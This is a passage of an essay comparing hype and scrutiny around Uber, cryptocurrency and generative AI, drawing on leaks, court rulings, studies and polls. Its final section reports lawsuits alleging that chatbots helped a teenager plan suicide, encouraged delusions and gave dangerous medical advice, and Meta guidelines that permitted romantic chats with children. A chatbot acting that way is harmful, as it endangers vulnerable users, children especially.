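In July 2022 The Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the Uber Files, more than 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017. Mark MacGann, the company's former chief lobbyist in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, had leaked them.

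The documents show that the company recruited academics to support its story. According to The Guardian, Uber paid Krueger about $100,000 for the American study and negotiated a €100,000 consultancy with an economist in Toulouse. The Financial Times then cited the French research in a 2016 article that presented Uber as a way out of the poor suburbs of Paris, which delighted Uber's executives. Horan, in *Uber's "Academic Research" Program*, had already accused the company of using famous economists to spread corporate narratives. The payments don't make the findings wrong, and Krueger's was never a secret. But before 2018, most of the research that reporters could find on drivers' pay relied on Uber's data.

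Uber also sought investment from media owners such as Germany's Axel Springer and the owner of the Times of India, hoping they would provide help with governments as well as money. This is unusually direct evidence that a company worked to get its framing into the news, and with the French study it succeeded.

Some executives privately doubted the claim that existing law didn't cover them. In 2014, as officials in Thailand and India tried to shut the service down, Uber's head of global communications told a colleague that the company sometimes had problems because it was simply illegal. MacGann later said that Uber had "sold people a lie" about what drivers would gain. He had reason to be angry, having been in a legal dispute with the company over pay before they settled, but the documents don't depend on his account. Uber said it would make no excuses for past behaviour that didn't match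 its present values.

### Whether drivers are employees

In the early 2010s, ridesharing companies claimed that they only supplied software, which would mean they didn't employ the drivers. That claim has been before the courts ever since, because employees in most rich countries have a right to a minimum wage and paid holidays, which contractors don't have.

In 2016 a British employment tribunal ruled against Uber, calling the idea that its London operation was a mosaic of 30,000 small businesses "faintly ridiculous". The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in February 2021. It held that drivers are "workers", a category between employee and contractor that carries the minimum wage and holiday pay, and that they are working whenever they are logged in, in their area and willing to take trips. Uber then began paying the minimum wage, but only from the moment a driver accepts a trip.

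The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2017 that Uber provides a transport service, which left member states free to regulate it as one. A 2024 directive on platform work requires them to presume that people who work through a platform are its employees if the facts show that it directs and controls them, unless the company proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to know how it will affect drivers' pay.

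California tried something similar with AB5, a state law that from January 2020 presumed workers were employees unless the company could show that they were independent. That November, about 59 percent of voters approved Proposition 22, a ballot measure that exempted app companies' drivers. Uber, Lyft and other app companies had spent more than $200 million on it. Bisom-Rapp and Coiquaud (2026) point out that the companies drafted the text, which voters received in an official state document, and that it implied the legislature was acting to harm drivers. They call the notion that contractor status protects drivers "risible".

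Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120 percent of the minimum wage, plus a payment per mile, but only from when they accept a trip until they complete it. If California drivers were engaged for 58 percent of their working time, as New York's were in 2018, the guarantee would come to about 70 percent of the minimum wage per hour worked (1.2 × 0.58), before the mileage payment and tips. New York's formula avoids this shortfall by dividing the required pay by the share of time drivers have a passenger. The California Supreme Court upheld Proposition 22 in July 2024. A law signed in October 2025 lets the state's drivers unionise and bargain collectively, but they remain contractors.

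### Why scrutiny came late

Passengers liked the service, with good reason. *The Competitive Effects of the Sharing Economy* (Wallsten, 2015) used data on more than a billion New York taxi rides and found that complaints about taxis fell as Uber grew more popular, which suggests that even people who never used the app gained from the competition. Chicago Booth's *The Economics of Uber Are Very Persuasive* reports that in 2014 almost all of a panel of leading American economists agreed that letting Uber and Lyft compete with taxis, under equal safety and insurance rules, would raise consumer welfare. One panellist wrote, "I don't see any externalities", meaning costs to people outside the transaction.

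The proposition reproduced in the Kent Clark Center's *Taxi Competition* was about consumers and didn't mention drivers. The panel gave a sound answer to it. When the same panel considered New York's limit on ridesharing vehicles some years later, Chicago Booth introduced the poll by citing traffic congestion and drivers' low wages.

New York offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In July 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to limit the number of new ridesharing cars. Uber ran television advertisements and added a "De Blasio's Uber" view to its app that showed 25-minute waits, and the city dropped the plan within days. In August 2018 the city council passed a limit despite similar warnings from the companies about waiting times and prices. By then the city had the report on drivers' pay, published a month earlier, and trips had nearly quadrupled between 2015 and 2017. Several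 taxi and livery drivers had killed themselves in 2018, and several scandals had damaged Uber's reputation. The comparison can't isolate the effect of data, but it shows that appeals to innovation and convenience no longer prevented a limit once the costs were large and documented.

National institutions mattered too. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, compared the United States, Germany and Sweden and found three very different responses to Uber, from a warm welcome to legal bans. German courts ruled that Uber's drivers didn't comply with the country's transport safety laws. Uber's pitch succeeded in one country and failed in another, so it can't be the whole explanation for either result, although it could have mattered more where regulators were weak.

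Money is another explanation. *Disrupting Democracy* (2016), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that Uber expanded in each city studied by turning money into political power. Proposition 22 is the best evidence for this view. Missing data can't have been the problem by 2020, because Parrott and Reich's report was two years old and New York's pay rule was in force. The companies won their most valuable political victory with an ordinary, expensive campaign about convenience and choice that didn't rely on claims of a new era of transport. They told Californians that drivers wanted flexible hours and that fares would rise without the measure. Voters may have believed that and been partly right, since many drivers did drive part-time.

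The revolutionary claims probably mattered most between 2012 and 2016, when legislators were deciding how to classify ridesharing companies. Officials rejected the claim that Uber was only software but accepted that it was new enough to need its own category, which most states defined in language close to the companies' draft. The laws covered insurance, background checks and permits, which people had already argued about in public. They did not cover drivers' pay, a harm for which no independent figures existed until 2018. Nobody appears to have surveyed the public in those years on how much drivers' pay mattered to them compared with the promise of a new kind of transport, so it is unknown whether the claims reduced their concern.

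## Cryptocurrency: promises of financial freedom and losses by small investors

A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can send to one another without a bank. A network of computers keeps a shared record, called a blockchain, of who owns which tokens. Bitcoin, the first and largest cryptocurrency, started in 2009. Most people buy tokens through an exchange, a company that takes ordinary money and usually stores the tokens for its customers. So people who want to avoid banks often rely on a firm that works much like a bank but has no government insurance for their deposits.

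In ridesharing, passengers mostly gained while drivers bore many of the harms. In cryptocurrency, many of the customers themselves lost money, and because prices are public, anyone could watch it happen. This should have made their losses easier to scrutinize than drivers' pay.

### Money without banks

The 2008 paper that proposed bitcoin, signed with the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, described electronic cash that people could send "without going through a financial institution". Promoters later promised that cryptocurrency would also let the more than one billion adults without a bank account save and send money with only a phone. This promise is harder to oppose than the first because critics seem to side with the banks that turned these people away.

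Advertising peaked in February 2022, when at least four crypto companies bought Super Bowl commercials. In the commercial for FTX, then one of the largest exchanges, the comedian Larry David played a man who dismisses great inventions throughout history, including the wheel and the light bulb, and then dismisses FTX. It told viewers not to miss out on "the next big thing". Apart from the comparison to great inventions, its only claim was that FTX was a safe and easy way to buy crypto. FTX was bankrupt nine months later, and the price of Bitcoin fell from about $42,000 on the day of the game to less than $17,000 at the end of the year.

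### Who lost money

Exchanges don't publish their records of each customer's gains and losses, so economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimated them. *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022) used an app-tracking firm's data on more than 200 exchange apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022. Nearly 40 percent of users were men under 35.

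The data show when people downloaded an app but not what they bought, so the economists first assumed that people bought bitcoin on the day of the download. Of all users, 73 percent had downloaded their app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000, which was above its price in October 2022, so these users would have been losing money. The economists then assumed that each person invested $100 in the month of the download and every month afterwards. In that case, 81 percent would have been losing money, and the median user would have lost $431 of the $900 invested.

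Both estimates depend heavily on the date. Bitcoin never cost more than about $69,000 during the study, but Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, report a price above $80,000 on 4 November 2026. Anyone who bought bitcoin during the study and kept it would now be ahead, at least before inflation, and the median user's remaining bitcoin would be worth roughly $1,900. The usual summary, that about three-quarters of small investors lost money, was a fair estimate for autumn 2022 but is wrong today for those who kept their bitcoin.

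Many people couldn't hold their bitcoin until its price recovered, or had bought other tokens. TerraUSD, a token that was supposed to stay worth one dollar, fell to almost nothing within days in May 2022. FTX's customers couldn't benefit from a recovery because the bankruptcy court valued their claims at November 2022 prices, so a customer with one bitcoin had a claim worth about $17,000.

Auer and colleagues also examined why people joined. When bitcoin's price rose by 1 percent, daily use of the apps rose by about 1 percent, with an average delay of two months. To check that prices were drawing in users, and not only the reverse, the economists looked at two outside events that moved the price. China cracked down on bitcoin mining, the computing work that maintains the record, in 2021, and unrest broke out in January 2022 in Kazakhstan, where many miners had moved. In the rest of the world,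 the inflow of new users fell by 30 percent after the crackdown and by 15 percent after the unrest. News of a crackdown may have put some people off directly, but the pattern fits the view that most users joined because the price was rising.

Rising prices may have drawn more people to cryptocurrency than talk of a new financial system did. But the study didn't measure advertising or news coverage, which also tend to increase when prices rise, so it can't separate their effects from the effect of prices.

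New investors in cryptocurrency can only buy coins that someone else is selling. Blockchain records show that holdings in wallets with less than one bitcoin tended to grow as the price rose, while holdings in wallets with more than 100,000 tended to shrink. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto shocks and retail losses*, found a similar pattern in the days after TerraUSD and FTX collapsed, and concluded that large investors had probably cashed out at the expense of small ones.

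The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that people lost money. Price changes and the study's other variables explained less than 1 percent of the variation in what wallets of each size held, and the shifts after the two collapses were about 1 or 2 percent. Some of the largest wallets belong to exchanges, which hold coins for many small customers. The BIS belongs to central banks, whose money bitcoin's founders hoped to replace, though this doesn't affect the data.

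Cornelli and colleagues estimated that crypto lost more than $1.8 trillion in value during 2022, and found hardly any effect on stock markets or wider financial conditions. That spared people who didn't own crypto, but it may also have eased the pressure for new rules, since governments tend to act fastest when a crash threatens the banks.

### Fraud

Americans reported losing $5.6 billion to fraud involving cryptocurrency in 2023, 45 percent more than in 2022, according to ABC News' *Americans lost $5.6 billion last year in cryptocurrency fraud scams* (2024). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, puts the losses for 2025 at $11.4 billion, about twice the 2023 figure and more than half of all losses reported to the centre.

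The larger figure overstates cryptocurrency's role in the harm. The FBI includes any complaint that mentions virtual currency, such as one from a romance scam victim who paid in bitcoin but might otherwise have paid by bank transfer. The narrower category of crypto investment scams accounted for $7.2 billion. Criminal groups based in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. They show victims invented profits on a fake trading platform, encourage larger deposits, and demand "taxes" when victims try to withdraw. Both figures exclude losses that victims never reported.

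A scam like this works only if the victim believes that an ordinary person can make a lot of money from crypto quickly. Legitimate companies had spent heavily on advertising to make that believable. No one knows how many victims those advertisements influenced, and the gangs also persuade people to invest in gold without the help of Super Bowl commercials.

### Inclusion on bad terms

In a 2017 article on student debt, the sociologists Louise Seamster and Raphaël Charron-Chénier coined the term "predatory inclusion" for giving an excluded group access to something valuable on terms that cancel out much of the benefit. Critics have since applied it to cryptocurrency because companies aimed their marketing at people with good reason to distrust banks. A 2021 commercial for Coin Cloud, an operator of bitcoin cash machines, featured the film director Spike Lee and described old money as oppressive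 and new money as inclusive. Bitcoin cash machines often charge more than 10 percent on each purchase. Coin Cloud filed for bankruptcy in early 2023.

In a 2022 survey of Americans with household incomes of at least $50,000, conducted by the investment firms Ariel and Charles Schwab, 25 percent of Black respondents owned cryptocurrency, compared with 15 percent of white respondents. Black respondents were about twice as likely as white respondents to think that the government regulated it. Auer and colleagues found that owners of Android phones, who earn less on average than iPhone owners, responded about twice as strongly as iPhone owners to rising prices. The JPMorgan Chase Institute studied the bank records of its parent company's customers and found that people with lower incomes had bought at higher prices than people with higher incomes.

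This is fairly good evidence of inclusion and bad timing. It is weaker evidence that the inclusion was predatory, because people can own a token without losing money on it, and a company that advertises to everyone will reach some groups at the worst moment without intending to. Researchers would need the exchanges' records of gains and losses by income and race to settle the question.

### The uses that are real

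Some people do get the financial freedom that cryptocurrency promoters promised. In Argentina, prices roughly tripled during 2023 while the government restricted purchases of dollars. Savings kept in pesos lost about two-thirds of their buying power. Many Argentines protected their savings by buying stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar. Migrants who send money home can also benefit. A bank or transfer company typically charges about 6 percent to send $200, and a stablecoin transfer can cost much less, although the family may have to pay to turn the tokens into cash.

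The Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry body, points to aid that reached people in Venezuela and to donations that the Ukrainian government used to buy supplies for the war. Auer and colleagues also give this defence some support. They found that people used exchange apps more as inflation rose. Turkey, where inflation was very high, was among the countries with the most downloads per person, but so were Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom.

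The same study counts against the claim that cryptocurrency mainly serves people without banks. Price rises drew in more users in countries with more bank branches, perhaps because people usually need a bank account to pay an exchange. Payment apps had the same effect, which would be odd if people were adopting crypto because they lacked a good way to pay. El Salvador provided a more direct test in 2021, when it made bitcoin legal tender and gave $30 to citizens who downloaded a government app. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households there. Most people who downloaded the app stopped using it after spending the bonus, and those who kept using it were mostly young, educated men with bank accounts.

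In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2021 found few unbanked people using cryptocurrency for payments. Only a small group paid with it, and 13 percent of that group had no bank account, compared with 6 percent of people who didn't use cryptocurrency at all.

Stablecoins serve these users better than bitcoin does, but the main ones depend on a company that keeps dollars in reserve, so they are not money without institutions. The Argentine saver's good reasons for using crypto also don't apply to an American who bought bitcoin after seeing a commercial. Promoters can use the first case to defend the second because both are called "crypto". Similarly, in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, praise for one AI product made people more willing to pay for another.

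### Who exposed FTX

On 2 November 2022, a report by CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, started the collapse of the exchange FTX. It described a leaked balance sheet from Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX itself had created, so each firm's finances depended on the other's. Binance, a rival exchange, said it would sell its own FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. It had secretly lent billions of dollars of customers' deposits to Alameda. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

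General business magazines had covered Bankman-Fried much more favorably. Three months before the collapse, Fortune put him on its cover and asked whether he was the next Warren Buffett. Profiles focused on his shorts, his hair and his plan to give his fortune away. Few of their readers could have understood a story about FTT, whereas CoinDesk's readers understood it immediately.

CoinDesk's story hurt its own owner, the crypto investment company Digital Currency Group. The group's lending business, Genesis, had to stop withdrawals two weeks later and went bankrupt in January. An owner with editorial control would hardly have allowed the article. Owners do sometimes interfere, though. The Bullish exchange bought CoinDesk in 2023, and the following year the site removed an unflattering article about the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun after his staff complained. Its editor-in-chief lost his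 job soon afterwards. Bankman-Fried's firm had also secretly lent millions to the chief executive of another trade outlet, The Block, who resigned in December 2022 when the loans became public.

Still, the trade press does print bad news about the industry. The Block's *Majority of bitcoin retail investors lost money in the last seven years* and Protos' *Whales profited from retail investors in 2022 crypto crash, report* reported the BIS findings plainly. Fortune, a general business magazine, also has financial ties to the industry, and discloses that Binance supplies some of its crypto price data.

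A specialist press is probably most useful for exposing fraud inside a company, because its readers have money at stake and want to know which exchange is about to fail. It has less reason to ask whether newcomers should be buying at all, since the industry's growth and much of its advertising come from them. CoinDesk's major story was about the solvency of one firm, while economists at a public institution counted small investors' losses.

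### The technologists' letter

In June 2022, three weeks after TerraUSD collapsed and five months before FTX did, 26 computer scientists and engineers wrote to the leaders of Congress. The *Letter in Support of Responsible Fintech Policy* (2022) urged them to be sceptical of claims that crypto is "an innovative technology that is unreservedly good", and to resist pressure for lenient rules. Its signatories included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the software writer Molly White and the programmer Stephen Diehl, who helped organise it. CoinDesk's report *Tech Experts Lobby Washington Criticizing Crypto, Blockchain* (2022) described the letter as the first concerted attempt to counter the industry's lobbying.

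The signatories disputed that blockchain was new, whereas most critics of a new technology accept its novelty and object to its effects. Ledgers that only allow additions date from 1980, they wrote, and blockchain had "latched onto concepts such as financial inclusion" to justify itself. They also rejected the argument that present losses are necessary for a better future. Scams and crashes, they argued, were inevitable results of the design and not "the growing pains of a nascent technology". The industry couldn't easily call the signatories afraid of technology, so L33tz questioned their competence instead in *In Support Of Responsibly Assessing Bitcoin And Fintech*, an opinion piece for Bitcoin Magazine.

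Some of the letter's claims were too sweeping. It said that blockchain systems can't have a way to reverse payments, but companies that issue stablecoins do freeze tokens. It also called the technology forever unsuitable for large-scale economic activity, but by 2026 mainstream finance was starting to adopt it.

The signatories also didn't ask for a particular law. Diehl, in *Congressional Letter Campaign*, reports that 1,700 scientists and technologists eventually signed, and explains that software engineers didn't feel qualified to write banking rules. This was honest, but it meant the letter warned legislators without giving them a proposal to vote on. Two of the senators who received it, Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, introduced a bill two months later that would have given much of the oversight to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency. Bankman-Fried supported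 the bill, and it stalled after his company failed, which did more to stop it than the letter did.

### Elections and laws, 2024 to 2026

Under President Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, sued several large crypto companies. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that the industry responded by spending $130 million in 2024 through political action committees, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. White signed the 2022 letter and is critical of the industry, but the figures come from public filings. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had also received the letter, lost his seat after the industry's committees spent about $40 million to defeat him.

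The advertisements in that campaign rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. They dealt with the usual subjects of an election, as the app companies' campaign for Proposition 22 had in California. Claims of a financial revolution would probably have hurt the campaign, because the public was already wary. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, three-quarters of Americans who had heard of cryptocurrency had little or no confidence that it was safe and reliable. The industry got friendlier politicians despite this distrust.

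In July 2025 President Trump signed the Genius Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency. It requires companies that issue stablecoins to back each one with a dollar or a similarly safe asset and to publish their reserves every month. That rules out designs like TerraUSD, so one of the worst losses of 2022 led to a binding rule. Lang and Price describe the law as helping to promote stablecoins and credit it to lawmakers the industry had helped elect. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it a "light-touch approach", according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

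The industry's larger goal was the Clarity Act, a bill of more than 600 pages that would divide oversight of other tokens between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC most of it. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that critics saw this as a way to escape strict supervision. Supporters emphasized safety more than a new era. Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase, the largest American exchange, said that tens of millions of Americans were investing without clear oversight, and called this "an abomination". Two years earlier, a *Coalition Support Letter* (2024) for a similar bill had listed the separation of customers' funds, which FTX had lacked, among the bill's protections. The consumer group Americans for Financial Reform argued in its *Letter to Congress* that an earlier bill would weaken protection for investors in the name of "crypto innovation".

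On 15 September 2026 the Clarity Act won 49 votes in the Senate and needed 60. Every Democrat and four Republicans opposed it.

In November the industry tried to influence the midterm elections and mostly failed. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, counts about $64 million spent in Ohio alone to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but Brown won. The industry did help Senator Pete Ricketts keep his seat in Nebraska. Fairshake, its main committee, won 29 of its 34 races, but most were in safe seats. According to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, the side that crypto and AI committees backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Democrats did well generally that year, so the losses don't show that voters were punishing crypto.

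Fairshake's spokesman told Lang and Price that members of Congress could now choose to protect consumers and jobs "or fight progress". Democrats will control Congress from January and may investigate the president's crypto businesses. Bitcoin, which most small investors bought, will have no federal law like the one for stablecoins until a new bill passes.

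## Generative AI since 2022: larger claims and rising public concern

Crypto companies advertised a financial revolution in 2022, but by 2026 their lobbyists were talking about protecting consumers. AI companies' claims instead grew from modest ones to predictions of superintelligence. Americans became more worried about AI over the same period, so the larger claims did not keep the public calm. They may still have influenced which harms people worried about and how long it took anyone to act.

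### What the companies wrote

OpenAI announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and made no claims about history or the economy. It explained how it had trained the model and warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote nonsense and would sometimes "respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior" (OpenAI, 2022).

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, discussed humanity's place in the universe. It acknowledged a "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption", but argued that the upside was so great that society could not, and should not, stop development forever. This revolutionary framing acknowledges the risks and uses the technology's historic scale as the reason to proceed.

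When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced the Gemini models in December 2023, he predicted that the move to AI would be bigger than the move to mobile phones or the web. In June 2025, Altman (2025) announced in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and expected "whole classes of jobs going away" while the world grew richer very quickly. In July, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He contrasted this with the plans of unnamed rivals, which he said might make AI "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society".

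Amodei was the most specific about whose jobs were at risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he gave the same share of jobs and time frame but used the softer word "disrupt", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought his remedies, which included progressive taxation, were more worth reading than his warnings.

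OpenAI published its own remedies in April 2026. Its summary of them, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, includes a national investment fund that would pay every citizen, higher taxes on capital, and benefits that expand automatically when AI displaces enough workers.

| Text | Who loses | Who gets hurt | What the company or its leaders would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT launch, November 2022 | Nobody mentioned | Users who get wrong, biased or harmful answers | Filter some content, collect feedback, update the model |
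| OpenAI, AGI plan, February 2023 | Society, through "disruption" | Victims of misuse and accidents | Work out with society "how to get it right" |
| Google, Gemini launch, December 2023 | Nobody mentioned | People exposed to biased or toxic output | Test the model before release |
| Altman, June 2025 | "Whole classes of jobs" | Anyone affected by a small flaw across hundreds of millions of users | Solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap |
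| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | People whose work rivals want to automate | Nobody named, only "novel safety concerns" | Choose carefully which models to publish |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Half of entry-level white-collar workers | Possible victims of biological weapons and hostile states | Back new taxes; the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Workers whom AI displaces | Targets of cyberattacks and biological attacks | Fund research on the ideas and hold discussions in Washington |

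Companies acknowledge losses more openly in the later texts than in the early ones. This counts against the simplest suspicion, that they talk about a new era to avoid discussing the people who will lose out. But they nearly always describe those people as a category, such as entry-level workers, and governments would pay for most of the help. OpenAI itself contributed a pilot programme to its twenty ideas, with grants of up to $100,000 each and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By June more than 400 people and groups had responded, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

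Readers disagreed about how seriously to take OpenAI's paper. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) saw a company presenting itself as humanity's responsible steward while under pressure from rivals and an approaching share sale. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* also recommended suspicion of the company's motives, but found the proposals more comprehensive than anything governments had produced. Both assessments can be right. OpenAI also acknowledged that AI "could widen inequality" without thoughtful policies, and Sim opened a news report, *OpenAI's Guide to Building an Open Economy and Resilient Society*, with that statement. The acknowledgment suggests that the company was not trying to keep people from thinking about distribution.

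None of the twenty one-line summaries mentions children or people in mental distress, although parents had sued OpenAI the previous August over their son's suicide.

### Advertisements for creative workers

Most customers never read these essays, but they do see advertisements. In *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) collected 53 promotional videos for generative AI products relevant to designers, writers, programmers and other creative workers. The videos dated from August 2022 to July 2024, and nearly all came from the companies' own YouTube channels. The researchers divided them into 248 segments and sorted the persuasive techniques into patterns.

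| Pattern | Videos (of 53) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI mysterious | 50 | Features called "magic", results shown without the prompts that produced them |
| Promising AI for everyone | 23 | "Let AI do the rest" |
| Prophesying a new future | 16 | "New era", "revolutionary change" |
| Giving AI human traits | 15 | The product as a "partner" or "muse" |
| Overselling the AI label | 11 | Comparisons with ChatGPT |
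| Creating fear of falling behind | 8 | A waiting list for an unfinished product |

Eight of the 53 videos included any statement about safety or compliance, such as that a device was not for medical use.

The pattern closest to revolutionary framing appeared in fewer than a third of the videos, and that count includes excitement about unreleased features. Companies seem to reserve talk of a new era for essays, investors and governments, while telling customers that the product is easy and a little magical. The figure of 50 is less damning than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues counted leaving out risks as a way of making AI mysterious, and few short advertisements of any kind list risks. They also settled their coding by discussion, so nobody knows how often independent coders would have agreed.

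The promise to free workers from dull tasks relates most directly to distributional harm. Many of the people it addresses are illustrators and copywriters who may lose paid work. Handing a task to AI can be a relief for a salaried employee, but it reduces the income of a freelancer who charges by the task. The study didn't ask viewers whether they noticed this difference.

### The retreat from job-loss claims

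On 5 May 2026 Amodei shared a stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, and sounded much more cheerful about jobs. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, named after a British economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. By the same logic, if AI does 90 percent of a job, people spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and produce ten times as much.

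Suppose ten lawyers each become ten times as productive. Whether they all keep their jobs depends on demand. If clients want ten times as much legal work, the firm still needs ten lawyers, but if they want only three times as much, it needs three. Amodei added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause "this big disruption". Lichtenberg points out that even a growing profession can leave its newest members without the work that beginners used to start on.

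Open Forum's *AI 'nothingburgers'* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei both walked back their job-loss claims as their companies prepared to go public. The change was small for Altman, who had already written in 2025 that people would find new things to do. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he was "not a long-term jobs doomer" but expected "a painful adjustment" over the next few years.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for Amodei's shift: the evidence had changed his mind, or the "bloodbath" talk had become a political liability. Nobody outside the company can tell which is right. The 2025 warning included a number and a date, so anyone could check it by May 2030. The recovery Amodei described in New York is harder to check because he gave no date for it.

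### What the polls measured

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
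|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the rise came between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and August 2023. The national figure has barely changed since then, but between 2023 and 2026 concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

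The trend differs by survey question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of respondents to a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Concern rose sharply in 2023, but it has not risen steadily on every measure since.

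Worry about jobs has grown more consistently. McClain and Park found that 71 percent expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. In Gallup's series, 79 percent expected fewer jobs within ten years, up from 73 percent the year before. Most Americans thus expect a distributional harm, despite what companies say about abundance. Gallup also found that the share of people under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29 to 41 percent in a year.

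The companies' promises may still be persuading people about medical research, which executives often mention. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 Americans on AI's likely effects in 13 areas. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good effects (57 percent) than bad ones (16 percent). More people expected harm than benefit even for American competition with China. Despite the optimism about medical research, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Similarly, in the experiments described earlier, optimistic texts raised people's hopes but did little to lower their demand for rules.

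### Chatbots and vulnerable users

Regulators first acted to protect vulnerable people from chatbots weeks after ChatGPT's release. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop using Italians' personal data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The next month the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of talking about climate change with a chatbot called Eliza.

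The American cases became public through lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on the app Character.AI. Most people learned of it that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

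In September 2025, weeks after the Raine suit, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. Parents testified before a Senate subcommittee the same month. New York had already passed a law in May requiring companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, and California passed its own in October.

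Meta is an example of a company whose conduct was far from its public vision. Two weeks after Zuckerberg's letter on personal superintelligence, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The story led to a senator's inquiry and a letter from 44 attorneys general. There is no sign that Zuckerberg's letter protected Meta from this scrutiny.

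The nearest thing to an overall count is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure how many people the chatbot harmed. Many were surely in distress before they used it, and some may have got help they wouldn't have found elsewhere. As with Uber's figures on assaults, outsiders depend on the company's own records and definitions.

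Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

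A court can test whether a product was safe for a 14-year-old but not whether an AI takeoff has started, so a lawsuit over misleading claims has to target a company's narrower statements, such as those about safety. Similarly, the Federal Trade Commission pursued Uber over a false figure for drivers' income.

### Data centres and electricity bills

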